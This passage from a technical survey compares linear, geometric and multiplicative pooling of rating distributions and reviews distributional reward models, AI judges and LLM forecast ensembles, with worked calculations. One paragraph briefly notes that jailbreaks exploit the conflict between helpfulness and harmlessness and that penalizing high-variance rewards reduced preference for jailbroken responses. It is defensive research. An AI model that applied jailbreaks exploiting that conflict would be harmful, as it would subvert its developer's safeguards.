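| Average, with stated confidence | 73.7 | 0.107 | 71.1 | 0.096 |
| The same average, with second choices | 74.5 | 0.106 | – | – |
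| Average of recalibrated confidence | 75.2 | 0.099 | 70.4 | 0.118 |

Much of the gain in F1 came from weighting votes by confidence. This accounts for 2.9 of the 4.3 points between the majority vote and the average with second choices on the tweets, and 1.9 of 4.0 points on the debunks. Keeping the label soft then roughly halved the calibration error. But on the debunks, plain label smoothing reduced the error just as much without using the shape of anyone's distribution.

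The Dawid-Skene results are the closest thing here to a test of linear against multiplicative pooling on human annotations. Without confidence scores, Dawid-Skene did slightly better than averaging on the tweets and far worse on the debunks. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor debunk results to the larger number of categories and the small number of articles, and suggest that smoothing the estimated error rates might help. Ten topics require 100 error rates per annotator. If an annotator never confused two topics, the estimated rate for that error is zero, and because the model multiplies the rates, a single zero can rule out the right answer.

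The last row of the table uses a method that adjusts each annotator's confidence before averaging. Its first step treats the stated confidence as evidence and combines it with a uniform prior over the categories. If $m$ is the number of categories and $s$ the stated confidence, this gives

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)(m-1)}.$$

The first step lowers a confidence of 0.7 to 0.44 with four categories and to 0.21 with ten. The second step multiplies the odds by a factor that reflects how often the annotator agrees with other annotators. The adjustment improved results on the tweets but worsened them on the debunks. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to having too few articles with several annotators, which makes agreement hard to estimate. The first step may also have contributed, because someone who reports 70% confidence has presumably already considered the alternatives. Applying a prior again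 counts those alternatives twice, which lowers the confidence severely when there are ten categories.

Differences of a point or less in these results mean little because the scores varied a lot between rounds of cross-validation. The test sets also consist mainly of items on which the annotators agreed and felt confident. Such items are suitable for testing whether a model finds a single right answer, but not how well it predicts disagreement.

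### Pooling the ratings of AI judges

Direct comparisons of linear and geometric pooling are easier to find for language models than for people. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) pools ratings from six small language models acting as judges. Each judge gives a probability to every rating on a scale of 1–5 or 1–10. For each response, a small neural network, the gate, uses the judges' distributions to assign each judge a weight. The system pools the distributions with these weights and uses the expected rating as its score. Training adjusts the gate so that the scores match human ratings.

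The main tests cover summaries, dialogue, reasoning, helpfulness and translation, each on both scales, which makes ten conditions. The measure is Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In an experiment that varied the type of gate and the pooling rule, the averages were:

| Gate | Linear pooling | Log pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed-forward network | 0.362 | 0.375 |
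| DeepSets, which ignores the order of the judges | 0.383 | 0.407 |

Log pooling did better by 0.013 with one gate and 0.024 with the other. Retraining with different random seeds changed the averages by much less. How the margin varies across kinds of data is less certain, because the comparison reports only averages over ten conditions, which use just five datasets.

The choice of weights had a larger effect. In the main experiment, the learned weights scored 0.383 and equal-weight log pooling scored 0.304. Log pooling with fixed weights that allow for the judges' correlated errors scored 0.341, as did the best single judge, picked separately for each condition. Liu and colleagues give no figure for an equal-weight linear pool, so a developer cannot tell from their results which rule to use without a gate.

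The advantage of log pooling may come from using more of each distribution. The expected rating of a linear pool is the weighted average of the judges' expected ratings. Suppose one judge reports (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) on a 3-point scale, and a second judge has an expected rating of 2. With equal weights, the linear pool's expected rating is 2.3 whether the second judge's distribution is concentrated on 2, at (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), or uniform. The log pool gives 2.17 in the first case and 2.33 in the second, so a more confident judge has more influence. A gate can reproduce some of this effect by changing the weights.

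### A log pool whose exponents do not sum to 1

The rule that Liu and colleagues selected is not quite geometric pooling. With gate weights $w_1,\dots,w_6$ that sum to 1, it divides every exponent by a temperature $T$:

$$P(k)=c\,P_1(k)^{w_1/T}\cdots P_6(k)^{w_6/T}.$$

With the chosen $T=0.7$, the exponents sum to about 1.43. If all six judges assign a probability of 0.8 that a response is accurate, the pool gives 0.88, which violates unanimity preservation.

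The rule is not externally Bayesian either. In the earlier example, two annotators start at 0.9 and 0.5, and a fact-check divides each one's odds by four. With equal weights and $T=0.7$, updating after pooling gives 0.55, but updating before pooling gives 0.40, because the fact-check is then counted $1/T \approx 1.43$ times.

Setting $T=1$ would make the exponents sum to 1 and barely lower the average correlation, which was 0.3828 at that setting and 0.3832 at $T=0.7$. But this wouldn't make the pool externally Bayesian. The gate computes its weights from the judges' distributions, so the weights could change if all the judges updated on a fact-check, which an externally Bayesian rule doesn't allow.

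An exponent total of 1.43 is also far from full multiplicative pooling, which would need 6 for six judges, or a temperature of about 0.17 with equal weights. Liu and colleagues tried only 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The judges' shared errors make it unlikely that multiplying would have worked well. Averaged over the ten conditions, the correlation between two judges' errors was 0.78. If six judges are equally accurate and every pair has this correlation, averaging their expected ratings leaves a share of

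$$0.78+\frac{1-0.78}{6}\approx0.82$$

of a single judge's error variance. Even an unlimited number of such judges would leave 78% of it.

The log pool was also sensitive to low probabilities, as log pools usually are, even though the system adds one millionth to every probability to avoid exact zeros. On translations rated from 1 to 5, one judge ranked responses somewhat worse than chance, and the equal-weight log pool of all six judges had a correlation of 0.002 with human ratings. Removing that judge raised the correlation only to 0.039. A pool of the best two judges reached 0.147, barely above the 0.141 of the best judge alone. The full system scored only 0.038 even though its gate gave the worst judge a weight of under 1%, so that judge was not the only cause of the low score.

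### Pooling forecasts of real events

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking of the two rules in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They used forecasts by 70 language models from ForecastBench, a collection of yes-or-no questions about future events. They formed 16 overlapping groups of models that had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. Within each group, they tested whether a pair of weaker models could match the strongest one.

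The measure is the Brier score, or squared error, averaged over the questions. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. They tested 1,121 pairs with fixed rules and with two rules whose weights they fitted on separate questions:

| Rule | Pairs that match the strongest model | Pairs within 5% of its score | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
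| Geometric, equal weights | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Multiplicative, with an estimated prior | 3.6% | 30.0% | 53.5% |
| Linear, fitted weights | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds, fitted weights | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |

With fitted weights, the linear rule does better than the log-odds rule, finding at least one successful pair in 11 of the 16 groups compared with 8. With equal weights, linear and geometric pooling perform about equally well, and which one ranks higher depends on the criterion. The open question is why fitting the weights helps the linear rule more than the log-odds rule.

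The answer probably lies in the weights, which need not sum to 1. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine groups with at least 4,000 shared questions each. In six of these groups, both fitted rules did best with the same pair of models, which allows a like-for-like comparison. Three of the six contain only three models, which leaves a single possible pair. The table shows the other three:

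| Pair | Linear weights | Linear Brier score | Log-odds weights | Log-odds Brier score | Strongest single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large | 0.52 + 0.14 = 0.66 | 0.148 | 0.43 + 0.34 = 0.77 | 0.170 | 0.177 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, one group | 0.37 + 0.36 = 0.73 | 0.138 | 0.36 + 0.45 = 0.81 | 0.153 | 0.159 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, another group | 0.44 + 0.25 = 0.69 | 0.146 | 0.33 + 0.34 = 0.67 | 0.167 | 0.144 |

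For the first pair, if both models give an event a probability of 0.8, the fitted linear rule returns 0.53, and if both give 0.2, it returns 0.13. The rule lowers every forecast by about a third, and its output can never exceed 0.66. The fitted log-odds rule instead moves the same forecasts towards one half, to 0.74 and 0.26.

Weights like these suggest that the models predicted "yes" too often. The linear rule can correct this bias by shrinking every forecast towards zero, but the log-odds rule cannot, because it has no constant term to shift all forecasts in one direction. Much of the linear rule's advantage may therefore come from an accidental correction for the base rate, which would make it weak evidence on whether arithmetic averages beat geometric ones.

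The fitted linear rule also depends on the question's wording. If both models give 0.8 to "the bill will pass", the rule gives 0.53. If the question is whether the bill will fail, both models should give 0.2 and the rule gives 0.13, which implies a probability of 0.87 that the bill passes. With a true linear pool, the probability that the bill passes is 0.8 under either wording.

Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibration alone explains their results by fitting a slope and a constant term to each weaker model's log-odds. The best recalibrated model matched the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups but matched the best pair in only 2. This shows that combining two models usually adds something beyond recalibration. It doesn't show which pooling rule is better, because they did not add a constant term to the log-odds pool.

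With newer models, the fitted rule looks more like an ordinary linear pool. For example, the weights for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Mini sum to 1.03. In one of the groups where only the linear rule succeeded, the weights sum to 1.00 and the best log-odds pair missed the strongest model's score by only 0.001.

### The multiplicative rule among the forecasters

The multiplicative rule in the comparison divides out a prior, as Dietrich and List recommend, but the prior has to be estimated, and the rule uses the average of the forecasts. If both models forecast 0.8, the estimated prior is also 0.8, so neither forecast counts as evidence beyond the prior and the rule returns 0.8. This loses synergy, the main attraction of multiplying. When the models disagree, the rule gives a more extreme result than the others. For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5, linear pooling gives 0.70, geometric pooling 0.75 and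 this rule 0.79. Its weak results are stronger evidence against estimating the prior this way than against multiplying with a known base rate.

The fitted log-odds weights are better evidence about multiplicative pooling. With two models and a uniform calibrating function, multiplicative pooling requires weights that total 2. In the best log-odds pair of each of the 16 groups, the total ranges from 0.76 to 1.58 and is usually close to 1, which is much nearer to geometric pooling. Shared training data could explain this, but overconfidence in the individual forecasts would also lower the total, and the weights alone don't show which is responsible.

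Peng and colleagues used scores on the test questions to identify the strongest model, the weaker models and the best pair. This is a fair way to test whether a good pair exists, but a developer who had to choose a pair in advance would do worse. The 16 groups also share many models and questions, so the 11 successes did not come from independent trials.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Multiplying every score by two thirds leaves their ranking unchanged, so Spearman correlation would not reflect the correction that seems to help the linear rule on forecasts, whereas the Brier score fully reflects it. Log pooling's advantage with AI judges is in ranking the responses, which does not show whether the pooled probabilities are accurate.

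The experiments also constrain the weights differently. Liu and colleagues let the gate's weights change with every response but make them sum to 1, so a linear pool cannot fall below all its members. Peng and colleagues keep the weights fixed across questions but let their total vary, which allows the pool to fall below all its members. Swapping these constraints might well change the ranking of the rules.

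The targets also differ. An event either happens or doesn't, and a bias towards "yes" can add a lot of error when many of the questions have low probabilities. Human ratings lie on an ordered scale, where a slightly wrong score adds little error. The judges' correlated errors probably explain less of the disagreement than these differences do, because they limit what either rule can gain. They matter more as a reason to avoid full multiplication.

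Neither study tests whether the pooled distribution resembles the distribution of human opinion. Liu and colleagues train and test on one human score per item and leave annotator disagreement for later work, and each forecasting question has a single outcome. Both results are therefore of limited use to a developer who wants a soft label to represent a divided population.

None of the four studies compares all three rules on the same human annotations. Wu and colleagues come closest, testing averages and a multiplicative model but no geometric pool. The data for a fuller test exist. Collins and colleagues released 6,200 individual distributions, the photographs have accepted correct labels, and CIFAR-10H supplies vote shares from a much larger panel. Researchers could score each pool against the correct label for the epistemic aim and against the vote shares for the population's view. They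 would first have to decide how to handle zero probabilities, because annotators marked many categories as impossible.

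## How reward models that predict rating distributions are built and tested

An early reason for predicting a distribution was a problem with ordinary reward models, which give each response a single reward. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what these models learn when people's judgments depend on "hidden context", which the model cannot see. This can include who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, or a lapse of attention.

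Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Most of the users are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grants less. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 80% of users value the grant information at 0 and other content at 1, while the other 20% value the grant information at 10 and other content at 0. On average the grant information is worth 2 and the other content 0.8, but users prefer the other content in 80% of comparisons, so it gets the higher reward. The researchers prove that a model trained by least squares on the values would learn the averages. That would require people to state values on a common scale, which they don't have to do when making comparisons.

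### The Borda count

With more than two responses, the rewards fitted by a Bradley-Terry model rank responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each response in the set. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings match exactly, assuming unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model free to give each response any reward.

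The main step is short. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, with $p(a,a)=1/2$. At the lowest loss, a tiny change in any one reward makes no difference, which requires

$$\sum_b p(a,b)=\sum_b \sigma(r_a-r_b)$$

for every response $a$. The left side is the Borda count times the number of responses. The right side is the same increasing function of $r_a$ for every response, so a higher Borda count means a higher reward. A penalty on large rewards adds another increasing term and leaves the order unchanged.

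Suppose three of five people rank three responses A-B-C, from best to worst, and the other two rank them B-C-A:

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.63 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.30 | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that preference learning inherits from the Borda count. If the dataset left out C, A would get a higher reward than B, so the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the developer collected. The three people who prefer A could also give it the highest reward by falsely ranking B last. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this kind of incentive to misreport.

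### What a predicted distribution adds

Distributional preference learning gives each response a distribution of values. In the version with bell curves, response A has a mean $m_A$ and a standard deviation $s_A$, and the model treats a comparison as a contest between two independent draws:

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice, as for an ordinary reward model.

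Comparisons can reveal the spread because a divisive response beats strong opponents more often than a less divisive one with the same mean. Suppose a good response has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. A response with mean 0 beats it 8% of the time if its standard deviation is 1, and 26% of the time if its standard deviation is 3. The units are arbitrary, since doubling every mean and standard deviation changes none of the probabilities.

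Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some raters preferred helpful answers and others preferred harmless ones. They used the predicted distributions to identify responses on which the two goals conflict. Many jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules) exploit that conflict. Penalizing wide distributions made the reward model much less likely to prefer the jailbroken responses. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the researchers described detecting hidden context as the method's main use, because high variance is a sign that a developer should look at the data more carefully. The spread represents differences between annotators or instructions, although inconsistency in one person's choices also widens it.

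### Four kinds of output

The simplest distributional reward model outputs a probability for each rating. It is trained to match either one annotator's rating or the vote shares of several, usually with cross-entropy loss, which leads to linear pooling. The model can represent two groups of annotators who disagree, wherever their ratings fall on the scale, but it cannot represent differences smaller than one step of the scale. With a 3-point scale, for example, it cannot distinguish people who are lukewarm from people who are just short of enthusiastic.

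A second design outputs a mean and a variance, usually of a bell curve. It can train on individual ratings, using the negative logarithm of the curve's height at each rating as the loss. A bell curve has only one peak, so it cannot represent annotators who split into two groups. If half of them rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, the best-fitting curve has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. It peaks at a rating nobody gave and puts about a third of its probability outside the 1-to-5 scale.

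Researchers who predict emotions from recordings have used a curve that stays on the scale. Pinitas and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, train small networks with squared error to predict the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the annotators' ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then convert these into a beta distribution with parameters

$$\alpha=\mu\phi,\quad \beta=(1-\mu)\phi,\quad \phi=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma^2}-1.$$

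A beta distribution can peak at both ends of the scale, but not at two points inside it. Camps of annotators at 2 and 4 on a 5-point scale give $\alpha=\beta=1.5$, a single hump centred on 3. The distribution's spread represents disagreement among annotators and was hard to predict. On one dataset, with six raters per recording, the best agreement between predicted and actual standard deviations was 0.28 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.54 for the means. On another, with three raters, the best figures were 0.65 for standard deviations and 0.80 for means.

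Dorka's *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) uses a third design that outputs a fixed set of quantiles, such as the values below which 10%, 50% and 90% of ratings fall. The targets are numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness. For the quantile at level $\tau$, the standard loss adds $\tau$ for each point by which the prediction $q$ is too low and $1-\tau$ for each point by which it is too high. At $\tau=0.9$, it penalizes a low prediction nine times as much as an equally large error in the other direction, so the loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below $q$. The quantiles don't specify the shape of the distribution between them or beyond the outermost ones.

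Wang, He and colleagues (2026) add in *Diffusion Reward Models* that predicted quantiles can be unstable at the extremes and can cross, with the 60% quantile below the 50% one. The bell curve is the only earlier design that cannot represent several peaks, though they argue that none of them can. If half the ratings are 1 and half are 5, a probability for each rating shows this exactly, and so do quantiles that jump from 1 to 5 at the middle.

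Their own design is a fourth kind, a generative model that draws random samples of the reward. In principle it can produce a distribution of any shape, though the samples only approximate that distribution.

All four designs have the same problem when each response has only one rating. The model learns how ratings vary among responses it represents similarly, and that variation includes both disagreement between annotators and differences in quality that the model doesn't detect.

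### Losses that take account of order

Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the probabilities of each rating separately, so it ignores how far apart two ratings are. Suppose an annotator gives a response a 5, and one model splits its probability evenly between 5 and 4 while another splits it evenly between 5 and 1. Both models get the same divergence from the annotator's rating, even though 4 is closer to 5 than 1 is.

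| Loss | Half on 5, half on 4 | Half on 5, half on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Cumulative cross-entropy | 0.69 | 2.77 |

The other three losses compare cumulative probabilities (the probability of a rating of at most 1, at most 2 and so on). The ranked probability score adds up the squared errors in these probabilities. The earth mover's distance adds up the absolute errors, which gives the average number of rating points that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Cumulative cross-entropy treats each threshold as a yes/no question and adds up the cross-entropies.

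The ranked probability score and cumulative cross-entropy are proper scoring rules, so the target is still the linear pool. If the developer averages the earth mover's distance to each rating, it can train a model to ignore the minority, as the reward $1-|p-y|$ would. With seven ratings of 5 and three of 1, predicting a certain 5 gives a lower average distance (1.2) than predicting the true shares (1.68). Converting the ratings into shares before computing the distance avoids this.

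Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, do count the shares first. They trained the same small network with four losses to predict ratings of offensive language, hate speech and toxicity, then computed the variance of each predicted distribution. The table shows the rank correlation with the actual variance of the annotators' ratings, averaged over five random splits of the data:

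| Loss | Offensive (3-point) | Hate speech (3-point) | Toxicity (5-point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.372 | 0.445 | 0.298 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.393 | 0.454 | 0.307 |
| The same, with a penalty for errors in the mean | 0.386 | 0.445 | 0.303 |
| Cumulative cross-entropy | 0.371 | 0.449 | 0.306 |

They conclude that Kullback-Leibler divergence does worst, particularly on the longer scale. The table supports this only weakly, since the largest gap is 0.021 and cumulative cross-entropy is marginally lower on offensive language. When they measured squared error in the predicted variance instead, Kullback-Leibler divergence did better on toxicity (1.061) than either version of the earth mover's distance (1.179 and 1.087).

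Lyu and colleagues found a more consistent benefit when they trained AI judges with the ranked probability score instead of cross-entropy. The predicted distributions were closer to the human ones in 39 of 42 comparisons on ordered scales, but the gain was modest. For their main judge, the average distance fell from 0.389 to 0.370.

### Diffusion Reward Models

Wang and colleagues leave a language model unchanged and train a network of about 12 million parameters to turn random noise into rewards, given the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. During training they mix each true rating $r_0$ with noise $\epsilon$,

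$$r_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,r_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $a_t$ sets how much of the rating survives. The network has to recover the noise, and the loss is the squared error of its guess. Squared error normally teaches a model the average. Here the network learns an average for every level of noise, which tells it which way to move a noisy value. When the noise is heavy, that is towards the middle of all the plausible ratings, and when it is light, towards the nearest peak. Starting from pure noise and repeating the step ten times gives one sample, and the default is 32 samples per response.

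The main version trains on 569,000 examples, each rated on some of 19 attributes. A second version trains on comparisons. These contain no ratings, so Wang and colleagues assign a target of 0.5 to the preferred response and −0.5 to the other, and add a Bradley-Terry loss. Two peaks in this version's output could simply reflect the two assigned values.

The test of the main version used HelpSteer2-Disagreements, in which several people rated each response from 0 to 4. It compared the human ratings with the model's samples and with a baseline that predicts the dataset's overall distribution for every response. Lower scores are better. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities and is at most 2.

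| Attribute | Prediction | Earth mover's distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Overall distribution | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Overall distribution | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model does better on every measure for helpfulness, but for correctness, the baseline that ignores the response is closer to the human ratings on two of the three measures. The diffusion model seems to place each response in roughly the right region of the scale without getting the probabilities of individual ratings right.

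Its samples also form separate clusters more often when people disagree. For helpfulness, they formed clusters for 37.6% of responses whose human ratings were at most one point apart, and for 55.5% of those with a wider range. Overall, 43% of responses had the wider range. These figures imply that about 53% of responses with clustered samples had the wider range, which is about ten percentage points above the overall rate.

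Wang and colleagues present the spread as human disagreement. The test supports that in part, but each training example supplies only one set of ratings, so the spread must also contain the model's own uncertainty. A sampling setting called guidance distorts it further. Guidance exaggerates the difference between what the network predicts with and without seeing the response. Ideally, a guidance scale of 7 draws from a distribution proportional to

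$$p(r)\left(\frac{p(r\,|\,\text{response})}{p(r)}\right)^7,$$

which is the base-rate-corrected multiplicative pool of seven identical reports. A scale of 1 would sample from the distribution that the network learned. Wang and colleagues chose 7 because it ranked responses best, with 65.6% accuracy on one benchmark compared with 57.6% at a scale of 1. A developer who wants the spread to match human ratings would need to tune the setting for that purpose.

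The samples still help identify unreliable decisions. When the model skipped the 30% of helpfulness comparisons on which its samples overlapped most, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. Penalizing spread when choosing among responses helped much less, by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. A chatbot trained with the diffusion model's rewards scored 74.8 on a test of conversation quality, compared with 73.6 for an ordinary reward model. The training used only the average of the samples, so this result is weak evidence about the value of a distribution.

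### Z-Reward and Human-Residual Steering

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) scores generated images on qualities such as realism and alignment with the prompt. The model gives a probability to each score on a scale from 1 to 5, and annotators score in half-point steps. Most training images have a single score. A large teacher model writes out its reasoning before giving the probabilities. Training rewards the teacher for an expected score close to the annotator's and for the right gap between the scores of two images from the same prompt. A cross-entropy loss also raises the probability of the annotator's score. A smaller model then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities without the reasoning.

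Jin and colleagues state that the distribution represents the model's uncertainty over neighbouring scores, not an observed distribution of annotators' scores. Much of the training depends only on the expected score, which is 4 whether the model splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5 or puts it all on 4. Only the cross-entropy loss distinguishes these two cases.

The teacher chose the image people preferred in 89.6% of cases, and the smaller model did so in 88.6%. These figures measure how well the models rank images, not how well they predict the spread of scores. Each test image has several scores, but Jin and colleagues drop the highest and the lowest before combining the rest. This removes careless scores, but it would also remove the score of a lone dissenter. If five people score an image 1, 4, 4, 4 and 5, only the three 4s remain.

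Human-Residual Steering trains on every annotator's rating, so its spread stands for disagreement between people. Lyu and colleagues measure Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence in the table above, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the results for their main judge were:

| Method | Distance from human ratings |
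|---|---|
| Unmodified judge | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 |
| Best method that adjusts only the output probabilities | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning the judge on human distributions | 0.338 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over the unmodified judge could therefore be achieved without changing its internal activations. Fine-tuning did slightly better still but trained about 88 times as many parameters. When Lyu and colleagues computed the correction from the test item's own human ratings, the distance fell to 0.179. This correction can't be used in practice because it requires those ratings in advance, but the result suggests that the judge can express human distributions fairly well and that the difficulty is predicting them from the text.

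In *Judging the Judges* (2026), several AI judges supply the reward. A judge with a wide rating distribution gets less weight, and if the judges' ratings are too far apart, the response has no effect on that training step.

### What five ratings can show

Any test against human distributions inherits the sampling error in the human ratings. Suppose a population is evenly split, with half giving a response the lowest rating and half the highest. The share of five randomly chosen annotators who give the lowest rating has a standard error of

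$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{5}}\approx0.22.$$

When opinion is evenly divided, five annotators split three to two 62.5% of the time, split four to one 31% of the time, and all agree 6% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the estimated proportion to 0.05 would take 100 annotators. Lyu and colleagues mention a dataset with 100 labels per example on whether one sentence follows from another. Its examples were selected from two earlier datasets, and the new majority label differed from the original in 25% of the examples from one and 32% of those from the other.

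Small panels can also make disagreement look like two camps. Suppose the population's ratings on a 5-point scale, from lowest to highest, are 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%. This distribution has one peak, but five annotators have a 55% chance of including both someone who rates the response 1 or 2 and someone who rates it 4 or 5. Zhang and Çöltekin warn that standard tests for two peaks become unstable with about five annotators. They propose an opposition index instead:

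$$2\times\min(P_{\text{low}},P_{\text{high}})\times(1-P_{\text{mid}}).$$

The index is 1 when half the ratings are low, half are high and none are in the middle. For items whose collected ratings gave an index near 1, the tested models predicted only about 0.4. Part of this shortfall may come from chance in the ratings. A population with 40% low, 20% middle and 40% high ratings has an index of 0.64, but four annotators drawn from it have a 15% chance of giving two low and two high ratings, which produces an index of 1. A good model should predict less than 1 for such an item.

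Sampling error also prevents a perfect model from scoring zero. For the single-peaked population above, a model that predicted the shares exactly would have an average L1 distance of 0.65 from the ratings of five annotators. If the HelpSteer2 panels were of that size and the ratings similarly spread, the diffusion model's 0.907 for helpfulness would be only about 0.26 above a perfect model's score.

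Some measures can give the wrong model a better score. Suppose 10% of a population would call a response poor and 90% would call it acceptable. When predictions are compared with ratings from panels of five, predicting the true shares gives an average L1 distance of 0.236, but predicting that everyone finds the response acceptable gives 0.200, because most panels contain no dissenter. Squared error does not have this bias. For the share who say "poor", it averages 0.018 when the prediction is the true share and 0.028 when the prediction is zero. A proper scoring rule applied to individual ratings, such as the ranked probability score that Lyu and colleagues report alongside their distances, can therefore be used to compare models fairly even with small panels, as long as there are many responses.

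## What each pooling rule does to a predicted rating distribution

In the rating example, one annotator reports (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for ratings 1 to 3 and the other reports (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). With equal weights and a uniform calibrating function, a reward model that learns the pooled distribution perfectly would predict:

| Rule | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
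| Linear | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Geometric | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Multiplicative | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 2 | 0.57 |

The mean is the same under every rule because the two reports are mirror images, but the shapes differ. Geometric and multiplicative pooling make 2 the most probable rating, although each annotator thought it only half as probable as their favourite. Both rules multiply the annotators' probabilities, and the product is larger for 2 (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) than for either favourite (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06).

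According to *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), linear pooling tends to preserve disagreement, while geometric pooling emphasizes regions of consensus. In this example, the input distributions agree only on the probability of rating 2, which is 0.3.

For many pairs of opinions, geometric and multiplicative pooling necessarily produce a middle peak. On a 3-point scale, a distribution is log-concave if $P(2)^2 \ge P(1)P(3)$, which rules out a dip in the middle. Both annotators' reports satisfy this condition. Multiplying two such inequalities, or taking their geometric average, gives another of the same form, so the geometric and multiplicative pools satisfy it too. The linear pool doesn't, since 0.30² is less than 0.35². *LLM-Prior* (2025) cites a theorem by Carvalho and colleagues that only geometric pooling always preserves log-concavity. Since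 multiplicative pooling also preserves it, the theorem must depend on conditions that exclude multiplicative pooling.

With ten annotators of each kind instead of one, the linear and geometric pools don't change. But the multiplicative pool gives rating 2 a probability of 0.97, even though none of the twenty annotators prefers that rating.

The multiplicative mean of 2 also depends on the uniform calibrating function. Suppose both annotators know that past responses received ratings 1 to 3 with frequencies (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Correcting for these base rates gives a pool of (0.42, 0.42, 0.17), with a mean of 1.75. The mean falls because the favourable report is close to the base rates and so adds little evidence to offset the unfavourable report, which is far from them.

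### When one annotator is surer than the other

Suppose the annotators judge another response. The first is nearly certain that it is poor and reports (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The second thinks it is probably good and reports (0.10, 0.20, 0.70).

| Rule | Pooled distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (0.50, 0.14, 0.36) | 1.86 | 0.84 |
| Geometric | (0.55, 0.23, 0.22) | 1.67 | 0.66 |
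| Multiplicative | (0.75, 0.13, 0.12) | 1.37 | 0.47 |

The linear mean is halfway between the annotators' expected ratings, 1.12 and 2.60, while the geometric and multiplicative means are closer to the more certain annotator's. If both reports were reversed, making the more certain annotator the enthusiastic one, the linear, geometric and multiplicative means would be 2.14, 2.33 and 2.63. Geometric and multiplicative pooling therefore don't penalize disagreement as such, and can favour a divisive response if its supporters are more certain than its critics.

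### Choosing between responses

This can change which response a system selects. Compare the response above, which divides the annotators, with one for which they both report (0.40, 0.45, 0.15):

| Rule | Mean of the divisive response | Mean of the agreed response | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.86 | 1.75 | Divisive |
| Geometric | 1.67 | 1.75 | Agreed |
| Multiplicative | 1.37 | 1.64 | Agreed |

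Some systems subtract a penalty for spread from the mean. Wang and colleagues subtract 0.4 standard deviations. At that penalty, the divisive response still scores higher under the linear pool, 1.49 to 1.47, but it scores lower once the penalty exceeds about 0.5 standard deviations. Under the other two rules, the agreed response has both the higher mean and the smaller spread, so it scores higher whatever the penalty.

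Another cautious method compares a lower quantile, such as the 30% quantile, which is the lowest rating with at least 30% of the probability at or below it. In the original rating example, the 30% quantile is 1 under linear and geometric pooling and 2 under multiplicative pooling. The one-third quantile is 1 under linear pooling and 2 under the other two, and the 10% quantile is 1 under all three. On a short scale, a quantile may therefore be the same under every pooling rule or differ by a whole point. The probability of a rating of at least 2 changes more smoothly, from 0.65 under linear pooling to 0.69 under geometric and 0.71 under multiplicative.

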